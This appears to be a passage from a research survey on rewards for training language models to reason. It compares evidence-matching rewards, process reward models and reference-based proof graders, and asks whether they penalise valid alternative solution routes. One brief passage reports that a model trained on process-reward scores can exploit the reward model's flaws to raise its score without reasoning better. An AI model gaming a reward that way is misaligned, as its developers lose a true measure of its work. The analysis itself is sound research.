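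This reward does not depend on which passages people marked, so it does not inherently favor sentences 1 and 2 over sentence 4. It also does not measure whether a quote supports the answer. The calculation never uses the correct answer, and an accurate but irrelevant quote can still earn a reward. In one example, the needed fact earned 0.91 and an irrelevant statement earned 0.38. However, relevant quotes scored higher than irrelevant ones in all of the researchers' controlled comparisons, including those with rare names and numbers. The model's score is the average over its quotes, which gives it some incentive to leave out weak ones.

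On LongBench v2, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 36.23% when trained with this reward and 31.81% when trained with a reward for the answer and format only, with the same instructions about quoting. Repeated tests of the trained model with different random seeds gave scores from 35.79% to 37.77%, a smaller variation than the gain. Yu and colleagues did not compare their reward with one for matching marked passages.

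Gao and Marttinen (2026), in *MAVEN*, did make that comparison. This is the evidence-state method from the first section, in which a model builds up a collection of evidence and can add, link or drop items before it answers. A second model measures how much the collection helps it predict the correct answer:

V = (surprise at the answer with no evidence − surprise with the collection) / surprise with no evidence

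The reward for adding an item is 0.6 times the immediate rise in V, plus 0.4 times the amount V would fall if the item were removed from the final collection. Suppose V is 1 when the collection is enough to answer the lighthouse question and 0 otherwise. Ignoring a cap on the immediate rise, the rewards would be:

| Sentences added, in order | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
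| 1, then 2 | 0.4 | 1 | – |
| 4 | – | – | 1 |
| 1, then 2, then 4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

A model earns credit for either route but loses some if it collects both, because no single sentence is then essential. It would also lose the separate reward for linking sentences 1 and 2. *MAVEN* therefore accepts alternative routes but discourages a model from keeping a second one as confirmation. *LongRLVR* penalizes keeping a second route only slightly.

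Gao and Marttinen's matching baseline rewards the model for a correct answer and for the F1 score between its final collection and the marked evidence. The table shows accuracy on LongBench v2.

| Model | Answer only | Answer and matching | *MAVEN* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.0% | 33.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38.8% | 40.1% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 43.5% | 44.6% | 48.8% |

*MAVEN* also beat the matching baseline on average on the other two tests, by 2.1 to 5.0 points on LongReason and 1.7 to 4.1 on RULER. The matching baseline beat the answer-only reward by only about 1 point on LongBench v2, compared with 4 to 7 points in *LongRLVR*. The smaller gain could be due to the different matching rewards the two projects used, or to Gao and Marttinen training on 9,000 questions rather than the 46,000 used in *LongRLVR*.

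The comparison is the best evidence so far that rewarding useful evidence can work better than rewarding a match, but the two methods also differ in how they give feedback. *MAVEN* gives feedback on each action, whereas the baseline scores only the final collection. When Gao and Marttinen calculated their own rewards from the final collection alone, the results were substantially worse. Much of the advantage may therefore come from more detailed feedback.

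A passage can also help a model predict an answer without supporting that answer. For a question about someone's birthplace, a sentence about the weather in Bergen might make "Bergen" easier to predict even though it doesn't say where they were born. Gao and Marttinen tried to reduce this error by measuring how well the evidence distinguished the correct answer from similar wrong ones. Accuracy for the 14-billion-parameter model rose only slightly, from 43.5% to 44.1%.

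The experiment was also poorly suited to showing the value of accepting other routes. Two-thirds of the training questions came from HotpotQA and two similar datasets, and the researchers lengthened the documents with unrelated or misleading text. Few of those documents are likely to contain a second complete route to the answer. They also scored the model's evidence by how much of the marked evidence it kept, so an alternative route would have counted as a failure. A more direct test would add a second route to some documents, as sentence 4 does in the lighthouse example, and measure how often each trained model uses it.

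## Step-by-step labels in mathematics

In most of the cases so far, people marked the evidence before the model answered, so a model rewarded for matching their marks could earn credit only for routes they had already thought of. In mathematics, people can instead read a model's solution and judge each step. This should protect alternative routes, because a person can accept a valid step that they would not have written.

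Suppose a class has 24 students. A third of them walk to school, a quarter of the rest cycle, and everyone else takes the bus. How many take the bus? One can count students: 8 walk, 16 remain, 4 of those cycle, and 12 take the bus. One can also use fractions: 2/3 of the class doesn't walk, and 3/4 of that group doesn't cycle, so 1/2 of the class, or 12 students, takes the bus. The two solutions share only the final number. A labeler who checks whether each step is true should accept both, but a program that looks for the numbers in the first solution would reject most of the second.

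### What the labelers saw

Labelers in the two founding studies of human step labels saw different information. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used grade-school word problems from the GSM8K collection. Each labeler saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and looked for the first major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it contained incorrect information, or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the correct solution.

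Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder problems from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. Their labelers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, "to avoid biasing them towards one particular path". They labeled steps as positive, neutral or negative, and usually stopped at the first negative one.

| | DeepMind, 2022 | OpenAI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Solution shown for comparison | Yes | No, only the final answer |
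| What made a step wrong | It was false or had to be undone | It was incorrect or unreasonable |
| Labels used in training | 9,856 steps in 1,560 solutions | About 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions |
| Entry test for labelers | At least 3 of 4 solutions labeled correctly | At least 75% agreement on 30 questions |

Both studies asked labelers to judge whether steps were valid, and neither defined a wrong step by comparison with a reference solution, although DeepMind's labelers could see one. In the bus problem, "1/2 of the class takes the bus" is true and the solution can continue without undoing it, so a labeler following either set of instructions should accept it.

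### Where a valid step can still lose credit

Uesato and colleagues noticed that a reference solution could influence their labelers. At first, they also asked the labelers to correct the mistaken step. Some corrections stayed too close to the reference, even when the model's earlier steps belonged to a different but valid approach. The same people made the labels while looking at the same reference, so the labels may have had the same bias, though the corrections don't prove it.

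The labelers also found it harder to agree on solutions with correct answers, which is where valid alternative routes appear. On the training data, which included many wrong answers, two labelers agreed on the first mistake 92% of the time, after the researchers removed the work of four unreliable labelers. On solutions with correct answers, they agreed 87% of the time on whether the whole solution was sound, but Cohen's kappa was 0.34, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement. Uesato and colleagues explain that a wrong answer usually follows from a fairly obvious mistake, whereas an error behind a correct answer can be subtle.

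The paper prints five randomly chosen solutions that labelers rejected despite their correct answers. The researchers consider one of them correct, and explain that the labeler objected to a blank step before the answer. That objection concerned format rather than an unusual route, and five examples are too few to estimate how often labelers rejected correct solutions.

Lightman and colleagues avoided the influence of a reference solution, but their labelers could reject a step for being unreasonable as well as for being incorrect. The detailed instructions also required an acceptable step to contain only computations that were easy to verify, so a correct step that compressed a long calculation into one line could get a negative label. The neutral label reduced this risk somewhat, since labelers could use it for a poor but technically valid suggestion, and the researchers counted neutral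 steps as positive when scoring solutions.

The entry test could also have narrowed the range of acceptable routes. Labelers had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time, and the researchers later removed people whose work declined too much. These checks exclude careless labelers, but they could also exclude someone with a consistently broader view of what is reasonable. The 75% threshold leaves some room for such differences.

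The researchers' choice of which solutions to label is a less obvious problem. In the second phase, which produced about 95% of the labels, they mostly showed labelers solutions that their current reward model scored highly but that had wrong final answers. In this phase, 13.2% of the solutions reached the correct answer, but 74.1% of the individual steps were correct, so the reward model had plenty of valid steps to learn from.

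This selection mainly corrects steps that the reward model wrongly accepts, because those solutions get high scores and labelers are likely to see them. When the reward model wrongly rejects an unusual but valid solution, the score is low and labelers will probably never see it. Lightman and colleagues estimate that choosing solutions this way made labeling about 2.6 times as efficient, but they measured efficiency by how often the reward model picked a correct answer. That measure barely depends on whether the model also accepts unusual valid solutions.

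Their scoring rule adds a small bias of its own:

score of a solution = P(step 1 is correct) × P(step 2 is correct) × … × P(last step is correct)

If the reward model gives every step a 98% probability of being correct, a 10-step solution scores 0.82 and a 20-step solution scores 0.67. A valid route therefore scores lower than a shorter one even if none of its steps has an especially low probability. The researchers describe this bias as slight.

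### What the labels achieved

Uesato and colleagues report two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems that the model answers incorrectly. *Trace error* is the share of correct answers that the model reached through at least one step that people judged wrong. The table shows both errors for two ways of training the model and three ways of choosing among 96 attempts at each problem.

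| How the model was trained | How its answer was chosen | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for correct answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome-supervised reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The first two rows compare a model trained to imitate human solutions with one rewarded for correct answers. Neither used step labels. The second model, which was free to find its own route, was almost as accurate as the first, but more of its correct answers rested on bad reasoning. In one example, it wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" before reaching the correct answer. Bad reasoning behind correct answers is the main argument for supervising steps.

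The trace error rates are imprecise. The researchers checked 200 correct answers per model, and the 19.8% rate would be 7.9% if both labelers had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough. For the imitator, the range was 4.8% to 18.0%.

Using human step labels made much less difference than using a reward model. Replacing outcome labels with step labels lowered final-answer error by 0.7 points and trace error by 0.9 points, and the change in trace error was well within the disagreement between labelers. The reward model trained on outcome labels had apparently learned to judge steps anyway. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the outcome labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer, and warn that this may not hold outside mathematics.

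They also tried automatic labels based on matching the numbers in intermediate calculations. Final-answer error was 15.9% with these labels, compared with 14.1% with human labels and 14.8% with no step labels. This result would be expected if number matching rejected valid calculations, like the fractions in the bus problem. But it is a single comparison with small differences, and the matching could also have accepted wrong steps that happened to produce matching numbers.

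Lightman and colleagues found a larger benefit from step-by-step labels, with more labels and harder problems. A model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and a reward model chose one solution per problem. The process reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome-supervised model and 69.6% for a majority vote. On recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the process reward model scored 72.9% and the outcome-supervised model scored 63.8%.

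The training data for the two reward models were not directly comparable. The outcome-supervised model was trained on about ten times as many solutions, sampled at random, while the process-supervised model was trained on step-labeled solutions, chosen because they were wrong but an earlier reward model had rated them highly. For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, with labels from their large process reward model instead of from humans. Process supervision still did better at every amount of data tested.

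None of these results shows how the reward models treated alternative routes. A reward model succeeds on a test problem if the solution it scores highest, out of 1,860, is correct. It could reject nearly all the other correct solutions, including every unusual one, and still succeed. Lightman and colleagues didn't use the reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their experiment can't show whether such training would have made that model stop using valid routes.

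A few of their examples are encouraging. For one trigonometry problem, only 0.1% of the solutions were correct, and the reward model gave its top score to one of them, which applied several identities in an order the researchers call "not-at-all obvious". It also accepted a solution that used guessing and checking, and another that used a clever factorization. These examples show that a reward model trained on human labels can recognize a rare route, but because the researchers selected them, they don't show how reliably it does so.

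### Labels without labelers

*LeanPRM* (2026) traces how developers have replaced human labels with automatic ones, most often the scores from sampled continuations described in the first section. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, object that such a score measures whether what follows the step succeeds, rather than whether the step is correct. If a model finishes the bus problem correctly 90% of the time after counting the walkers but only 40% of the time after writing 2/3, writing 2/3 gets a lower score even though the two steps are equally valid.

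*LeanPRM* uses labels from Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, to train a verifier that reads ordinary language. Lean accepts any step that follows from the earlier ones, whichever route the solver takes. The hard part is translating a step written in words into a formal statement with the same meaning. A poor translation can make a valid step fail.

Another approach compares the solving model's steps with a reference solution. In *SPARE*, Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych (2025) have a language model match each of the solver's steps to the corresponding reference steps, explain its reasoning and then label the step. The solver can combine several reference steps into one or split one into several. The paper states that the method doesn't penalize valid alternative paths.

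The prompt is less clear about this. It tells the language model to label a step incorrect if it "doesn't match or is factually incorrect" with respect to the reference and the question. Taken literally, the "or" would make 2/3 incorrect in the bus problem, because the counting solution doesn't contain it. The paper's definition of a "no step match" error is more lenient, because it applies only if the step also can't be inferred from the question. In the sample output, the language model accepted a step that matched nothing in the reference, although the step did little more than restate the problem.

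Rizvi and colleagues compared reference-guided labels and labels from sampled continuations with manual labels on 56 MATH solutions. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 76.2% for reference-guided labels and 76.4% for continuations. The reference-guided labels were better at recognizing correct steps, while the continuations were better at catching wrong ones. This is evidence that a reference need not make a grader reject more valid steps. However, the sample was small, and the researchers did not distinguish steps on alternative routes from steps that resembled the reference.

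### A reward for matching one solution

*StructReward*, published in August 2026, uses a reference solution more rigidly. It trains models on problems with images, and each step they write must end in a result, such as a number. A program compares these results in order with the results of the correct steps in one reference solution. An earlier reward model, not a person, decided which reference steps were correct. The reward is

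r = 0.10 × format + 0.25 × correct + 0.75 × correct × m × (1 + 0.15 × consistent)

The first two terms are for following the required format and giving the correct final answer. The fraction m is the share of the model's steps that match the reference. "Consistent" is 1 if the last step's result equals the final answer, and 0 otherwise. The table applies the formula to the bus problem, with the counting solution as the reference. The final answer is 12 in every row.

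| Results of the model's steps | Steps matched | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 16, 4, 12 | 4 of 4 | 1.21 |
| 2/3, 1/2, 12 | 1 of 3 | 0.64 |
| 2/3, 1/2 | 0 of 2 | 0.35 |
| 8, 16, 4, 12, 24 | 4 of 5 | 0.95 |
| 12 | 1 of 1 | 1.21 |

A complete solution by fractions receives about half the reward of one by counting. The lowest reward for a correct answer is 0.35, which is given only when no step matches the reference. This happens less often than one might expect, because most solutions state the answer in their last step and the reference usually contains it too. In the third row, the model's steps end at "1/2 of the class", and the number of students appears only in its final answer.

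The last two rows of the table show side effects unrelated to alternative routes. In the fourth row, the model checks its work by adding 8, 4 and 12 to get the full class of 24. This lowers the reward, because the check matches nothing in the reference and the last result is no longer the answer. In the fifth row, the model skips the working and writes a single step with the answer, which earns the maximum. The models first trained on examples with 3 to 12 steps, so they wouldn't start out writing single-step solutions, but the formula gives no extra reward for showing the work.

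*StructReward* acknowledges that a valid alternative may receive only partial credit. It gives credit for matching steps only when the final answer is correct, so a wrong answer can't receive more than 0.10. Across three models of different sizes, average accuracy was 4.0 points higher than before training. But the full method also includes training on worked solutions and on detecting errors, and no reported comparison omits the reward for matching steps, so the gain is not evidence that matching helped.

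### Wrong steps that score well

Process reward models can also make the opposite error by accepting wrong steps. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, 2026) tested a widely used one, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, on a benchmark of labeled steps. It accepted 69.3% of the wrong steps and rejected only 4.3% of the correct ones. They attribute this partly to unbalanced training data, since 73.1% of the step labels in PRM800K are positive, and partly to a loss that scores each step separately instead of comparing alternatives.

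A less lenient reward model in the comparison, GenPRM-7B, accepted 26% of the wrong steps but rejected 48% of the correct ones. A developer who used it as a reward would penalize valid reasoning about half the time, whether or not the reasoning was unusual.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that accepting wrong steps is the more harmful error. Suppose a reward model accepts or rejects whole solutions, a model writes a large number of them, and the developer uses one that was accepted. If the reward model never rejects a correct solution, the chance that the chosen one is correct approaches

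p / (p + (1 − p) × a)

where p is the share of solutions that are correct and a is the share of wrong solutions that the reward model accepts. If 20% of the solutions are correct and the reward model accepts half of the wrong ones, this is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one in three, and writing more solutions doesn't help. If the reward model accepts no wrong solutions, the chance approaches 1 even if it rejects many correct ones. The researchers conclude that rejecting correct solutions mainly slows the search.

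That conclusion is less reassuring for alternative routes. It assumes the reward model makes only one kind of error. If the reward model in the example also rejected half of the correct solutions, the chance of choosing a correct one would fall from one in three to one in five. More importantly, the argument is about finding one correct answer, but training on the reward also changes which routes the model takes. If the reward model consistently rejects the same valid route, the model will learn to avoid it, and the developer may not see the loss in the model's accuracy as long as another route works.

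Their remedy, PRISM, trains the reward model on pairs of steps to score the correct one higher. About 26,000 pairs came from PRM800K. The researchers made more by treating a later step from the same solution as a wrong continuation at an earlier point, which brought the total to about 220,000. They acknowledge that such a step may be true. In the bus problem, "12 take the bus" would count as a wrong step if it came directly after "8 walk".

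Training on these pairs teaches the reward model to reject leaps, including valid ones by a solver who can do the intermediate steps without writing them down. Adding the pairs lowered the share of wrong steps accepted from 60.6% to 47.1%, but raised the share of correct steps rejected from 7.2% to 12.7%. Missing steps can be a fault if people need to follow the reasoning, but penalizing them means the model rewards a particular style of explanation as well as validity.

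A small language model trained with PRISM also solved more GSM8K problems, with an accuracy of 42.5%, compared with 31.2% when trained with the original reward model. On a set of olympiad problems, where an unusual idea is more likely to matter, accuracy was 4.0% with PRISM and 5.0% without it. Both scores are too low to support a conclusion about whether the model lost other valid routes.

### How often sound solutions fail

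ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark, comes closer to measuring how often process reward models penalize valid reasoning. It tests whether a reward model can find the first error in a solution or recognize that there is none. Rizvi and colleagues report results for several reward models, including their own. The table shows how often each model flagged an error in an error-free solution, and how often it found the first error in a flawed olympiad solution.

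| Reward model | Sound MATH solutions flagged | Sound olympiad solutions flagged | Olympiad errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels from PRM800K, 7B | 9.9% | 12.7% | 35.7% |
| Reference-guided labels, 8B | 8.4% | 12.4% | 3.3% |
| Reference-guided labels, 3B | 10.8% | 15.0% | 11.1% |
| Sampled continuations (Math-Shepherd), 7B | 18.0% | 28.9% | 15.0% |
| Skywork, 7B | 37.8% | 68.1% | 17.9% |

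The model trained on human labels did best overall, finding the most errors while flagging few sound solutions. The larger reference-guided model flagged slightly fewer sound solutions but found almost no errors, so it was probably accepting nearly everything. This is good evidence for human step labels, although the models also differed in size, starting point and amount of training data.

Every model in the table flagged more sound solutions on olympiad problems than on MATH. Unfamiliar routes could be part of the reason, but olympiad solutions may also be longer or harder to follow. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), the benchmark's main finding was that the process reward models then available typically failed to generalize to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. They also did worse than language models prompted to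 criticize a solution step by step.

These figures do not separate unusual solutions from ordinary ones. They do show that the model trained on human labels rejected at most 12.7% of the sound olympiad solutions for being unusual. But it could still have rejected every unusual solution if, say, only 5% of the sound solutions took an unusual route. Researchers could measure the rejection rate for unusual solutions directly by collecting several verified solutions to each problem, having mathematicians rate how unusual each one is, and comparing the rejection rates.

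### Learning from final answers again

Mistakes in a process reward model do more damage in training than in a benchmark. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on these scores can learn to exploit systematic flaws in them, raising its score without improving its reasoning. Final answers in mathematics are much harder to exploit, so some researchers have gone back to using them as feedback.

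Jia and colleagues learn to score steps from final answers alone, on the principle that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link. After each step, their reward model estimates the probability that the solution so far contains an error. Training combines these estimates into one for the whole solution:

P(error) = Σ wₜ × pₜ, with wₜ proportional to exp(pₜ / α)

Here pₜ is the estimate after step t, and the weights wₜ add up to 1. A small α gives nearly all the weight to the highest estimate. With estimates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 and α set to 0.2, the combined probability is 0.87, compared with 0.37 for a simple average. The loss depends on how well the combined probability predicts whether the final answer is wrong. When the researchers used only the highest estimate, the reward model learned to judge only the complete solution and gave meaningless scores to the earlier steps.

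The training uses no reference solution, so both solutions to the bus problem count as correct. The method located errors better than earlier methods that also learned step scores from answers. Its weakness is that it assumes every step behind a correct answer is correct, so a solution that reaches the right answer despite a mistake trains the reward model to accept a wrong step. Uesato and colleagues' labelers found mistakes behind 11% to 20% of the correct answers from models that didn't use a reward model.

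Rewarding final answers also helps little when a model almost never gets one right. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on long chains of deduction, such as working out a dish's price from a series of comparisons with other dishes. Half the questions lacked a necessary fact, and the correct answer to those was "Unknown". Training compared the rewards for different attempts at the same question, so a model learned nothing when every attempt failed. Rewarded only for the final answer, all three models ended up answering "Unknown" to every pricing question and got 50% right.

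The researchers then added one correct, program-generated solution to each group of attempts, as if the model had written it. Accuracy on the pricing questions rose to 61%, 66% and 99% for the three models. The reward still depends only on the answer, so the model doesn't have to match the program's solution, and a correct attempt by another route gets the same reward.

The pricing questions can't show whether the models would keep using other routes, because each answerable question has only one route to its answer. Two of the models also learned without being given solutions. When Liu and colleagues trained them on easier questions first, the model that had reached 66% reached 94%, and the one that had reached 99% reached 97%. The smallest model still answered "Unknown" to everything, so it benefited only when it had a correct solution to learn from.

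## Mathematical and scientific proofs scored against one reference

Labeling every step of every attempt is expensive, so some developers score every model's proof against one complete proof written by a person. This is more likely to mark down a valid alternative than checking only the final answer, because two sound proofs of the same statement may have no steps in common.

### One tree for each science question

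*EntailmentBank* contains 1,840 grade-school science questions, each with a proof of its answer in ordinary language. Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues describe the dataset in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (2021). They trained three annotators to arrange facts into *entailment trees*. An annotator joins two or more facts to draw an intermediate conclusion, then joins that with other facts or conclusions until the tree reaches the hypothesis, which is the question and answer rewritten as a statement. Each tree took about 20 minutes, including a review by another annotator, and each question has only one tree.

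A model receives the hypothesis and some facts and has to build a tree. To make automatic scoring possible, Dalvi and colleagues treated the human tree as the only valid one, apart from changes in the order of its parts. They thought a second valid tree was unlikely when the model had few facts. In the hardest version, where the model searches a large collection of facts, they removed the facts most similar to those in the human tree so that models couldn't use them to build another valid tree.

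The scoring works as follows:

1. For each intermediate conclusion in either tree, a program lists the original facts that it rests on.
2. It pairs each of the model's conclusions with the human conclusion whose list is most similar. Similarity is the number of facts in both lists divided by the number in either. If there is a tie, the first human conclusion wins.
3. A step counts as correct only if its inputs exactly match those of the paired human step. The program also checks whether the model chose the right facts and whether its conclusions are close enough in wording to the human ones.
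4. The overall score is 1 if the facts, steps and conclusions are all correct, and 0 otherwise.

The alignment allows different wording and order, but not a different way of combining the facts. Suppose the hypothesis is "The pot conducts heat better than its handle" and there are four facts.

1. Copper conducts heat well.
2. The pot is made of copper.
3. Wood conducts heat poorly.
4. The handle is made of wood.

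The annotator combines facts 1 and 2 to conclude that the pot conducts heat well, then combines 3 and 4 to conclude that the handle conducts heat poorly. A model instead combines 1 and 3 to conclude that copper conducts heat better than wood, then combines 2 and 4 to conclude that the pot is copper and its handle is wood. Either pair of conclusions proves the hypothesis.

| Facts joined | Right facts | Steps matched | Overall score |
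|---|---|---|---|
| 1 with 2, 3 with 4 | 100% | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| 1 with 3, 2 with 4 | 100% | 0 of 3 | 0 |

The model's last step also fails to match the human tree's. The two conclusions it uses as inputs each share one fact with each human conclusion, so every similarity is 1/3, and the tie-breaking rule pairs both with "the pot conducts heat well". But the human tree's last step has two different conclusions as inputs. A model that joined facts 1 and 2 correctly and then made a mistake would get a higher step score than this valid proof.

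Four facts can be joined two at a time into 15 different trees, and six facts into 945. Most of these trees make no sense, but longer proofs still give a model more opportunities to differ from the annotator without being wrong. When the facts were mixed with irrelevant ones, the best model in the study got a perfect score on 79% of questions where the annotator's tree had one step, and on none of the 52 where it had three. Longer proofs are also harder, so differences in structure explain only some of this drop.

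Dalvi and colleagues checked how often the automatic score was wrong. They judged 58% of 50 trees to be correct, compared with 35.6% under the automatic score. If the automatic score accepted no invalid trees, it rejected almost two-fifths of the valid ones, most often because the model had combined the right facts in a different valid way, such as using two steps where the annotator used one. Most of the rejected trees were invalid, though, so the score was a reasonable rough measure of progress but unreliable for judging any single proof.

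### The tree as a training reward

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *RLET*, turned this alignment into a reward for reinforcement learning. Their model chooses two sentences, combines them into a conclusion, and repeats until the tree is complete. Each step then gets +1 if its inputs exactly match those of the paired human step, and −1 if they don't. Steps also share in the rewards that follow them:

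total for step k = rₖ + γ × rₖ₊₁ + γ² × rₖ₊₂ + …

Here rₖ is the reward for step k alone, and γ, which was 0.99 in the better version, gives slightly less weight to later steps. In the pot example, the first step of the human tree gets 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97, while the first step of the other valid tree gets −2.97. Training makes the human tree's first step more likely and the other tree's less likely, as if comparing copper with wood were a mistake.

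Reinforcement learning raised the F1 score for steps from 50.1% to 54.6%. Most of that gain didn't depend on the alignment, since rewarding exact matches with the human tree raised the score to 53.9%.

Liu and colleagues also checked the first 50 test trees by hand and found that 76% had a valid structure, compared with 48% under the automatic score. One reason for the gap is that their model joins only two sentences at a time, while about 26% of the human test trees have a step that joins three or more, so it can never match those trees completely. The best earlier model scored 70% by hand and 44% automatically. After training toward the human trees, the new model still produced many valid trees with other structures. Without a hand check of the same model before reinforcement learning, it is unclear whether the reward made such trees less common.

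### Competition proofs and marking schemes

Proofs in mathematics competitions are too varied for a program to compare step by step, so researchers have language models grade them. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues built a grader called ProofGrader and tested it against expert grades (*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, 2025). They collected 145 problems from six competitions and had o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each write a proof for every problem. Experts graded the 435 proofs from 0 to 7, the usual scale in such competitions.

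These experts saw a reference solution and a marking scheme that Gemini had written from it, whereas OpenAI had withheld reference solutions from the people who labeled PRM800K. Their instructions were to use the scheme as a guide and give credit for other valid methods. They could also see an AI-generated judgment of each proof, which may have brought their grades closer to those of an AI grader.

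A marking scheme divides the seven points among the main steps of a solution. For a proof that a certain polynomial has a non-real root, the scheme gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for showing that two related polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position, 2 for deducing that a third polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row, and 2 for proving that such a polynomial can't have only distinct real roots. A solver can earn the last 2 points with either of two standard theorems, because the reference solution gives a proof by each.

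When a scheme has several complete routes, the grader, under Gemini's instructions, scores each one separately and keeps the highest total. This is like the best-match rule for combining lawyers' marks. It protects the routes in the official solution, but not routes that Gemini failed to identify and so couldn't list.

A proof by an unlisted method is most likely to be scored too low when it is unfinished. A grader can recognize that a complete proof by another method deserves 7 points. But the scheme for the polynomial problem gives 3 points to a solver who gets halfway by the official method, while someone equally far along another route may not have completed any listed step. The experts who reviewed early versions of the schemes noticed this problem. For one competition problem, Gemini's scheme gave partial credit for steps in the official solution, whereas the competition's own scheme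 gave it for proving weaker versions of the result by any method.

### Do references make graders stricter or fairer?

ProofGrader uses o3 to grade each proof five times with the reference and marking scheme, and takes the median. Its scores differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average. It scored 12.2% of the proofs more than a point too low and 10.8% more than a point too high.

Ma and colleagues read 50 of the proofs with large grading errors. When the grader gave too little credit, it had usually penalized a false start that the proof later abandoned, counted one mistake twice, or demanded a justification for something trivial. They don't list unfamiliar methods among the causes, which is mildly reassuring, although 50 proofs may include few that take an unusual route.

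They also varied what o3 saw before it graded. In the table, bias is the average amount by which o3's score was above or below the experts'.

| What o3 saw besides the proof | Average error | Bias | Within one point of the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 1.68 | +0.92 | 49.5% |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | +0.48 | 65.3% |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 | 72.8% |
| Both | 0.96 | −0.01 | 76.5% |

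Without the reference or scheme, o3 gave weak proofs, those that deserved 0 to 2 points, an average of 1.7 points too many. On one problem, it called a proof essentially correct and gave it full marks. With the reference and scheme, it found that an inequality in the same proof was false and gave it 1 point. Of the 20 largest disagreements between the two versions of the grader, 80% involved proofs that looked sophisticated but had fundamental errors.

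Proofs that deserved 5 to 7 points scored 0.8 points higher on average when o3 had both documents. These proofs should have lost points if references mainly made graders reject unfamiliar arguments, so the gain is good evidence that a reference can help a grader recognize sound work as well as catch errors. However, the average combines proofs that resemble the reference with proofs that don't, so a gain for the first group could hide a loss for the second.

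Another experiment suggests that some of the grader's agreement with experts came from using the same scheme as they did. When Ma and colleagues had Gemini write new schemes with the same instructions, o3's average error rose from 0.96 to 1.16, and it was 1.20 with schemes written by o3. If the grader had judged only whether each proof was valid, a different but equally good scheme should have made little difference. The new schemes may have been worse, but partial credit also depends on how a scheme divides the points, and there is often no single correct way to divide them.

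Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, also found that references matter most for partial credit. They tested graders on 90 solutions to difficult olympiad problems and on solutions from MathArena, a website where human judges grade models' competition answers. Without a reference, Gemini 2.5 Pro separated complete proofs from incomplete ones fairly well but gave too much credit to proofs that made little progress. A developer who only needs to know whether a proof is complete may therefore not need a reference.

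However, labeling proofs only as correct or incorrect loses useful information. In a separate test by Ma and colleagues, o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and different graders each chose one proof per problem. The proofs chosen by a grader that used only these two labels averaged 2.48 out of 7. ProofGrader's choices averaged 4.14, close to the 4.62 average of the best available proofs.

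### Written rules for other methods

ProofGrader's instructions put mathematical validity first and agreement with the reference last. They describe the reference as an "anchor for sufficiency, not exclusivity", meaning it shows what is enough for full marks but isn't the only acceptable proof. If a proof uses another valid method, the grader should match its steps to those in the marking scheme that do the same job, and shouldn't deduct points for omitting steps that method doesn't need.

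RefGrader tries to find a more suitable reference by grouping solutions from an online mathematics forum by their main ideas and picking the group closest to the proof it is grading. It then writes a marking scheme from that group's solution. One version awards points for *milestones*, which are intermediate statements in the reference that the proof also establishes, either exactly or in an equivalent form. On the MathArena solutions, this version had an average error of 1.26 points, compared with 1.49 for the basic five-step version and 2.32 for a grader with no reference. Mahdavi and colleagues did not compare the closest reference with a fixed one, so it is unclear how much the choice of reference helped.

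RefGrader also counts a contradiction with the reference as an error in the proof. That is sensible if the reference is correct, since a correct proof can't contradict it. But when the model groups forum posts, its instructions are to keep solution attempts even if they are incomplete or potentially incorrect. A correct proof could therefore lose points for disagreeing with a faulty post.

A rule that is inconvenient in testing can do more harm in training. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a small 4-billion-parameter model to write olympiad proofs. During reinforcement learning, the model made 16 attempts at each problem. Another model, GPT-OSS-20B, used a marking scheme to grade each attempt from 0 to 7, and that grade was the reward.

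The researchers left the reference solution out of the final grader because including it slightly raised the average error, from 1.19 to 1.26, measured against Gemini 3 Pro's grades. The route in the human solution could still influence the reward, because they followed Ma and colleagues' method for writing marking schemes, which starts from an official solution.

They also compared five sets of grading instructions on 438 MathArena solutions with human grades. A strict version of ProofGrader's instructions had the lowest error, 1.21, compared with 1.43 for the flexible version. The strict instructions still call the reference an anchor, although the grader no longer receives one, and tell the grader to match another method's steps to the scheme. But they also tell it to "auto-penalize" a proof that omits a step in the scheme, while the flexible version tells it not to if the step is unnecessary.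 A grader can't follow both strict rules when a valid proof doesn't need one of the listed steps.

| Grader | Human work it uses | Treatment of another valid route | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EntailmentBank* score | One tree | Different steps fail | Evaluation |
| RLET | One tree | −1 for each different step | Training reward |
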